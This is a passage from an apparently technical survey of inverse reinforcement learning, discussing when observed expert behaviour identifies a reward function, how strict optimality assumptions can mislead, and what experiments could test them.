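Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues, at the end of the last section, is a much more pessimistic result. When rewards can depend on the next state, we can choose any average reward for each state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed, and some reward function will fit the old data perfectly and have those averages under the new probabilities.

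In the proof, the rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two equations for each such pair. They must add up to the old average when weighted by the old probabilities, and to the chosen number when weighted by the new ones. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward could give 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. Another could give −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to go right yields an average of 1 under both. If the grid stops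 being slippery and every step goes straight, trying to go right yields 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

The theorem covers tiny changes in the transitions as well as large ones, but tiny changes require very large rewards, like the 1,000 and −1,000 in the earlier example. Limiting the size of rewards would therefore restore some protection.

The result also fails in this form when rewards depend only on the state and action, because r(s,a) is then the same in both environments. Skalse and colleagues state explicitly that their strong conclusion relies on the larger class of rewards. The appropriate class depends on the expert. For example, a driver who minds crashing, but not the manoeuvre that sometimes leads to a crash, has preferences about next states.

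A change in the discount factor causes problems even when rewards are defined on states and actions. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go to its destination directly or by way of a stop. Suppose γX is added to the reward for going to the stop and X is subtracted from the reward for leaving it. This is potential shaping, so the value of each route stays the same at the original discount factor γ. At a different discount factor γ′, the value of the route through the stop changes by (γ − γ′)X. With γ = 0.9, γ′ = 0.91 and X = 1,000, the value falls by 10, which could easily reverse the agent's choice.

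### Which uses each definition supports

The next table assumes that the expert fits the definition, that the observer knows the expert's policy in every state, and that rewards are bounded and don't depend on the next state. The last column is about changes in the transitions, with the discount factor fixed.

| Definition | Reproducing the behaviour | Ranking all policies | Acting in a new environment |
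|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | No | No |
| Strict | Yes | No | No |
| Margin | Yes, even if planning is slightly inaccurate | No | Only after small changes |
| Soft, rewards on states and actions | Yes | Yes | Approximately, after small changes |
| Soft, rewards on states | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the original environment links the states closely enough |

Small changes alter the advantages only slightly, so a margin keeps the expert's action ahead of the alternatives. Without a margin, the gap may be so small that even a small change could reverse it.

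The entries for soft optimality are the most favourable, but they depend on measuring the expert's frequencies accurately, which becomes harder as the expert becomes more consistent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee for rewards learned from two experts also weakens as the experts become more consistent. Their bound on the loss in a new environment includes the factor exp(2R/[(1 − γ)λ]), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and γ = 1/2, that factor is about 55 when λ is 1 and about 3,000 when λ is 1/2. The bound is a worst case, and actual losses may be much smaller.

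## Whether theory alone can justify a stricter definition

All of these uses depend on the expert fitting the definition. An expert fits strict optimality only if every action it avoids is worse by the expert's own standards. Some arguments that the expert meets this condition use no evidence about the expert. They start from what an explanation has to do, how rare ties are, what an observer can learn or how a rational agent would plan.

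### Rewards that permit everything

The zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, so it doesn't seem to explain any. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this idea into a measurement. In its example, a mouse goes left or right, wherever the cheese is. The researchers propose a utility function for the mouse, work out how an agent optimising it would behave, and measure how well this predicts the mouse's moves.

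If the mouse wants the cheese, we can predict every move, but if it has no preference, our guesses will be right only half the time. Ten successful runs are therefore 1,024 times as probable if the mouse wants the cheese as if it moves at random. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that turned left out of habit would look just as purposeful, so the cheese has to change sides between runs.

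*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures something similar in bits. If someone knows an agent's reward but nothing about its environment, learning which policy is optimal there gives them n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. This holds for any reward on states that isn't constant, while a constant reward gives them no information. With two states, two actions and a non-constant reward, they learn 2 bits, because each of the four policies is optimal in exactly a quarter of all possible environments.

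These are good reasons to prefer other rewards to the zero reward, but they don't show that the zero reward is false. Someone who always uses the left of two identical doors may have no particular reason for doing so.

Strictness also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) also proves the result we saw earlier, that every deterministic policy is strictly optimal for some reward on state-action pairs. So no deterministic behaviour can contradict the claim that an expert is strictly optimal unless we restrict the rewards, for instance to those that depend only on the state.

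### The rarity of ties

A second defence of a stricter definition is that it will almost never exclude the true reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on this idea when it describes the best action in each state as "generically" unique.

The proof uses how often a policy visits each state. A policy's return is the sum of each state's reward times its visit frequency, so two policies with different frequencies tie only if the reward satisfies one exact equation. The rewards that satisfy it form a hyperplane, which has no volume, just as a line has no area. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there are finitely many such hyperplanes. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) concludes that a reward drawn from any continuous distribution has zero probability of producing a tie. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022)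 proves the same for the best visit frequencies from every starting state.

When rewards depend only on states, two actions that lead to the same state always tie, so several optimal policies can still have identical state frequencies. Almost every reward function on state-action pairs has exactly one optimal policy, because each action has its own reward.

But the same theorem makes strictness nearly useless. Excluding ties changes nothing for an observer who starts with a continuous distribution over rewards. It makes a difference only for an observer who assigns ties a positive probability, and for that observer it has the same probability of excluding the true reward.

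Ties occur in many ordinary tasks, because people often care about a result and not how they get it. In chess, for example, the usual reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Without discounting, every move that keeps a forced win is equally good, and there are often several.

### A grid with two shortest routes

In a grid of four squares, the expert starts in the lower left and can go right or up. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. The step that reaches the upper-right square earns 1 and ends the task, and every other step earns 0. The discount factor is 1/2.

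Going right and then up earns 1 on the second step, which is worth 1/2 at the start. Going up and then right is also worth 1/2. The expert always goes right first, perhaps because it is a program that checks its actions in a fixed order, starting with "right", and switches only when it finds a better one.

Going up at the start has an advantage of zero under the true reward, but the expert never does it, so strict optimality and maximal support both rule out the true reward. If we add a bonus of 0.01 for going right at the start, the new reward meets both requirements. The observer would then infer that the expert likes going right, when it only wants to reach the far corner.

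With a bonus this small, the mistake is nearly harmless, but requiring a margin makes it worse. Suppose the observer fixes the reward for reaching the corner at 1 and requires a margin of 0.3. The inferred reward might then include a bonus of 0.3 for going right. Suppose also that mud in the lower-right square later delays anyone who goes that way by one step. Under the true reward, the muddy route is worth 0.25 and the clear one 0.5. Under the inferred reward, the muddy route is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and the clear one is still worth 0.5, so an agent that plans with the inferred reward walks through the mud.

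The results on the rarity of ties don't apply here, because the task didn't come from a continuous distribution. The two middle squares have exactly the same reward because the expert cares about neither. Harwood and colleagues also give a version of the theorem in which the environment is random and the reward is fixed. This version allows exceptions in a set of environments with zero volume, and every environment with a transition probability of exactly zero, including every deterministic grid, belongs to such a set.

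Even if no two real routes are exactly equal, the expert's habits can still rule out the true reward. If the route on the right is a few centimetres longer and the expert takes it out of habit, its behaviour isn't even weakly optimal under the true reward. The ordinary definition then excludes that reward, and so does any stricter one.

The recordings don't necessarily count against a tie either. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is indifferent between the routes, and a 25% chance that it favours each one. If an indifferent expert picks a route at random and keeps to it, half of the indifferent experts and half of the others would always go right, so seeing the expert do this leaves the chance of indifference at 50%. If an indifferent expert instead chooses afresh on every trip, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of going right on ten trips out of ten, and seeing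 this lowers the chance of indifference to about 0.2%. Whether the record supports strictness therefore depends on how the expert breaks ties, which the theory of optimal policies doesn't specify.

### What an observer can learn

Another argument, suggested by the work on margins, is that an observer can rely only on rewards that make the expert's action clearly better than the alternatives. If the action is only barely better, a tiny error in the observer's model can reverse the comparison.

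Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that inferences are robust to small errors in the observed policy exactly when the behavioural model gives clearly different policies to clearly different rewards. They also prove that no continuous model does this for all rewards. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. The result therefore covers soft optimality and Boltzmann rationality, which are both continuous.

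In the two-state example, suppose a soft-optimal expert has λ = 1 and a discount factor of 1/2. If being in B earns 0.02 more than being in A, the expert chooses to go to B (or stay there) 50.25% of the time. If A earns 0.02 more, the figure is 49.75%. These two experts rank all policies in opposite order, but an observer would need more than 100,000 decisions to tell them apart with 95% confidence. Fixing the overall size of the reward doesn't help, because a large shaping term can supply the required size without strengthening the preference.

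Requiring a minimum gap between rewards does help. If the two states' rewards must differ by at least 1, an expert chooses the state they prefer at least 62% of the time, so a few dozen decisions are enough to tell which state that is.

This helps the observer, but it has no bearing on what the expert wants. People can slightly prefer one brand of tea to another. An observer who can't detect such a preference should report that it is unknown. Assuming a margin would instead give a confident answer that may be wrong.

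A more promising version of the argument considers how the expert learned its policy. An agent that learns from noisy experience will struggle to find the better of two nearly equal actions. If many agents with the same reward learn separately and all settle on the same action, that action is probably much better than the alternatives. But this inference relies on evidence as well as theory, and the agents could also agree because of a shared habit. Copies of the program that lists "right" first, for example, would all go right even if both actions were equally good.

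*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies no-regret learners, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero over time. It finds that an observer can generally infer only which action the learner prefers in each state, because the learner needn't show how it ranks the others. Inferring more requires a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality. The paper points out that this is a poor model of limited reasoning, since an agent would have to know the value of every action exactly to make mistakes in the right proportions.

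### What a rational agent would plan

A policy can earn the highest possible return and still include terrible choices in states the agent never reaches, because those choices don't affect the return. A plan to drive on the left in Norway is bad even if the driver never goes there and so loses nothing by it. On this view, a rational agent's policy should be optimal wherever the agent might find itself.

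This is a fair account of an ideal agent, and it supports testing rewards in every state, but it doesn't support strictness. Every policy is optimal from every state under the zero reward, and in the grid the expert's plan is the best one from every square. A rational agent needs some way to choose between equally good actions, and always picking the first is as rational as tossing a coin.

Real agents may also fall short of the ideal. An agent with limited time has no reason to work out what to do in states it never visits. The argument for a stricter definition is stronger if the expert sometimes takes actions it didn't intend, because it could then end up in any state and would need a plan for each one. But we would have to find out whether the expert makes such mistakes and whether it plans for them.

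Rationality also does not require one policy to be optimal under all discount factors or in all environments. A rational agent changes its plan when its circumstances change. For example, if mud covers the lower-right square, the expert should go up first.

### Separating the reward from the planner

All these arguments depend on the assumption that the expert is good at getting what it wants. Suppose a traveller takes a direct train, although a route with several changes would be slightly faster if every connection worked. As Skalse and Abate note, an agent with limited abilities might do this to avoid strategies that are sensitive to mistakes. But the traveller might instead be a perfect planner who dislikes changing trains.

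*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) generalizes this problem. It models a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the person's policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with that policy if the planner returns it when given that reward function.

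If the planner can be any function from rewards to policies, any reward is compatible with any policy, because one such planner ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. More observations don't help, even in other environments, because the planner can return whatever the person does there.

They also ask how badly a helper could do if it doesn't know the person's reward. Regret is the best possible return minus the return the helper gets. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a start in A, the worst possible regret is 4, which occurs when the helper earns −1 on every step but could have earned 1 each time. Each of the four deterministic policies has this regret under some reward. Tossing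 a coin on every step lowers the worst case to 2.5, which is still more than half the maximum.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out useless ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They describe three simple but useless pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any deterministic policy.

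- The planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy, and the reward is zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.

Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three useless pairs. The shortest program for each useless pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program that produces a compatible pair, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably exclude the useless pairs.

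Simplicity also isn't enough to distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the person's real reward and have their real planner reverse it back before doing anything else, the policy is the same and the program is barely longer, but the reward is now the opposite of what the person wants.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to reproduce that difference. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational.

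In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be derived from observation. They note that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and infer that people must already share such assumptions.

### A stricter definition as an assumption about the planner

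Every definition of optimality is an assumption of this kind. Weak optimality is the assumption that the planner always returns an optimal policy. Strict optimality adds the assumption that the planner never had to break a tie. For deterministic experts, an observer could justify the added assumption by assuming that the reward has no ties, or that the planner would have varied its choices in a tie. Neither of these follows from the meaning of "optimal".

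The next table shows how the rewards in these pairs fare under the two definitions.

| Planner | Reward | Weak | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | Zero | Passes | Fails |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the expert does | Passes | Passes |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the expert does | Fails | Fails |
| Optimal, but picks the first of several equal actions | 1 for reaching the far corner of the grid | Passes | Fails |
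| Discounts hyperbolically and gives in to temptation | The naive gym member's real preferences | Fails | Fails |

Assuming any kind of optimality rules out the third pair and the reversed version of a strictly feasible reward. Requiring strict optimality also rules out the zero reward, but it keeps the reward that only restates the policy. It doesn't help in the gym member's case, where the real preferences fail even the weaker definition because the planner isn't optimal.

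### Replies to Mindermann and Armstrong

One reviewer of the NIPS paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) complained in a published review that it makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. The reviewer added that standard methods for choosing among rewards don't promise to find the true one, but still perform well enough and offer some guarantees. Another reviewer thought that the regret result added little to Everitt's theorem, and that the claim about the complexity of human biases needed more support, but found the authors' explanation of that claim convincing and raised the paper's score.

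The complexity claim is the weakest step, because a complicated pair can still be part of the shortest program that produces the policy. Human behaviour comes from human brains, so the shortest way to compute what a person does might be to compute what they want and how they plan. Then the useless pairs would contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer. Mindermann and Armstrong present this step as a conjecture with qualitative support.

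Critics also say that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, which nobody believes. A physicist could explain every event in history by an empty starting state and a law that lists all the events in order. But a physicist who could predict everything would have little left to do, whereas someone who could predict everything a person does would still have to decide which parts of the behaviour to help with and which to treat as mistakes.

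Even if these replies succeed, the reversed reward remains. It is only a few symbols longer than the real one, which is little basis for a conclusion about what someone wants. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude it in most cases. This assumption is much weaker than strict optimality, and few people would dispute it.

### Which mistakes in the behavioural model are tolerable

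Some assumption about the planner is unavoidable, so the effect of a slightly wrong assumption matters. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider an observer who assumes one behavioural model while the expert follows another. They ask when the inferred reward is still guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly.

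| Observer's assumption | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes all optimal actions and no others | None | None (the ranking is uncertain even without a mistake) |
| The expert is Boltzmann-rational | The expert follows any other rule by which it sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often | Wrong temperature |
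| The expert is soft-optimal | Wrong temperature, and some others that have no simple description | Wrong temperature |

The grid is an example of the first row. The observer assumes the expert takes every optimal action, but the expert takes only one, so the inferred reward wrongly makes going up a mistake.

The earlier expert who slips 20% of the time, whatever the slip costs, is an example of the second row. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will misjudge the sizes of the gaps but still find the correct optimal policies. But if an indifferent expert goes right 60% of the time out of habit, the observer will again infer a preference for "right", because it is the most frequent action, even though it isn't the only optimal one.

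None of these models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a tiny error in either can put the inferred reward about 0.5 or more away from the true one, on their scale from 0 to 1.

These results concern the worst case over all rewards, including those with huge shaping terms or huge differences between possible next states. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards could avoid some of the problem. In the two-state example with rewards on states, suppose a soft-optimal expert has a discount factor of 0.5 and values being in B at 1. An observer who assumes 0.51 infers a value of 0.98. Even an observer who assumes 0.9 infers 0.56, which is too low but still gives the right ranking.

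Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also find that small biases in the model of the person can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if an adversary designs them. Under conditions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They test this in control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the result compares rewards by their numerical values, so two rewards can be close and still rank policies in opposite ways. It also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL.

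In practice, using the wrong model of a person can matter more than how irrational the person is. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases in random MDPs and a driving task. Always assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the observer's inferences far more than switching between biases the observer knew about. For example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a bigger one further away, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. Some biases made inference easier when the observer knew about them.

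*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* predicts that every method of learning rewards will depend on assumptions about ethics and human psychology that are partly wrong. It describes theory as useful for making these assumptions explicit and showing how much depends on them. This is a more modest goal than showing that a particular assumption is true.

### What evidence would support a stricter definition

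The most direct test is to observe the expert's choice when two options are equal. In the grid, an experimenter could offer 0.001 for going up first. An expert who is indifferent between the routes should accept, while one who values going right at 0.01 should refuse. The experimenter can measure the preference by raising the payment until the expert switches. If the expert is a program, the experimenter can also list its actions in a different order. If it then goes up, it was following a habit, and strict optimality is the wrong definition for it.

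An experimenter can also change how much the future matters by giving the task a fixed chance of ending after each step, which has the same effect as discounting. If the expert doesn't otherwise discount, raising the chance of continuing from 50% to 90% raises the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9. An expert with the earlier example's rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 in A would then stop leaving A, while one rewarded for being in B would still leave. If the observed expert's policy doesn't change, this is evidence for requiring optimality at both discount factors.

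Changing the environment is often easier than recording more behaviour. A robotics lab can easily alter the weight or friction of an object, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the observer has a fixed list of environments and chooses where to watch the expert next. It visits each in turn until it has a reliable first estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for acting well.

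The resulting loss in the worst of the listed environments provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are listed. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

The guarantee assumes a soft-optimal expert with a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. If the expert falls short of soft optimality, the guarantee gets an extra error term proportional to the shortfall. The guarantee doesn't cover experts who always take the best action. For them, a change in the environment is informative only if it makes a different action best. In the grid, mud in the lower-right square is informative because an expert who only wants to reach the corner will switch to going up, while one who values going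 right at 0.3 won't.

Governments sometimes run such experiments unintentionally. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a model in which economists estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The economists used the model to predict what people would do under other tax rates, although the tax had hardly varied in the past. If Denmark cut the tax, the response would test both the inferred preferences and the behavioural model used to infer them.

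Finally, one can ask the expert to rank several policies. Unlike a single policy, a ranking can contradict the claim that the expert has some reward. There are 24 ways to rank the four deterministic policies in the two-state example without ties. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, only 12 of these rankings fit any reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* also finds that half of the strict rankings are possible in a small environment with four policies. In the two-state example, if the expert puts its own policy first, only three of the six ways to rank the others are possible, and all three place "always stay" above "stay in A, move from B". An expert who reports the opposite order either doesn't have a reward of this form or has misjudged what the policies would earn.

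Experts' reports of their own preferences can also be unreliable. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. An observer who relies on these reports therefore needs a model of how they relate to the experts' preferences, and can check that model against the choices the experts make when the options change.
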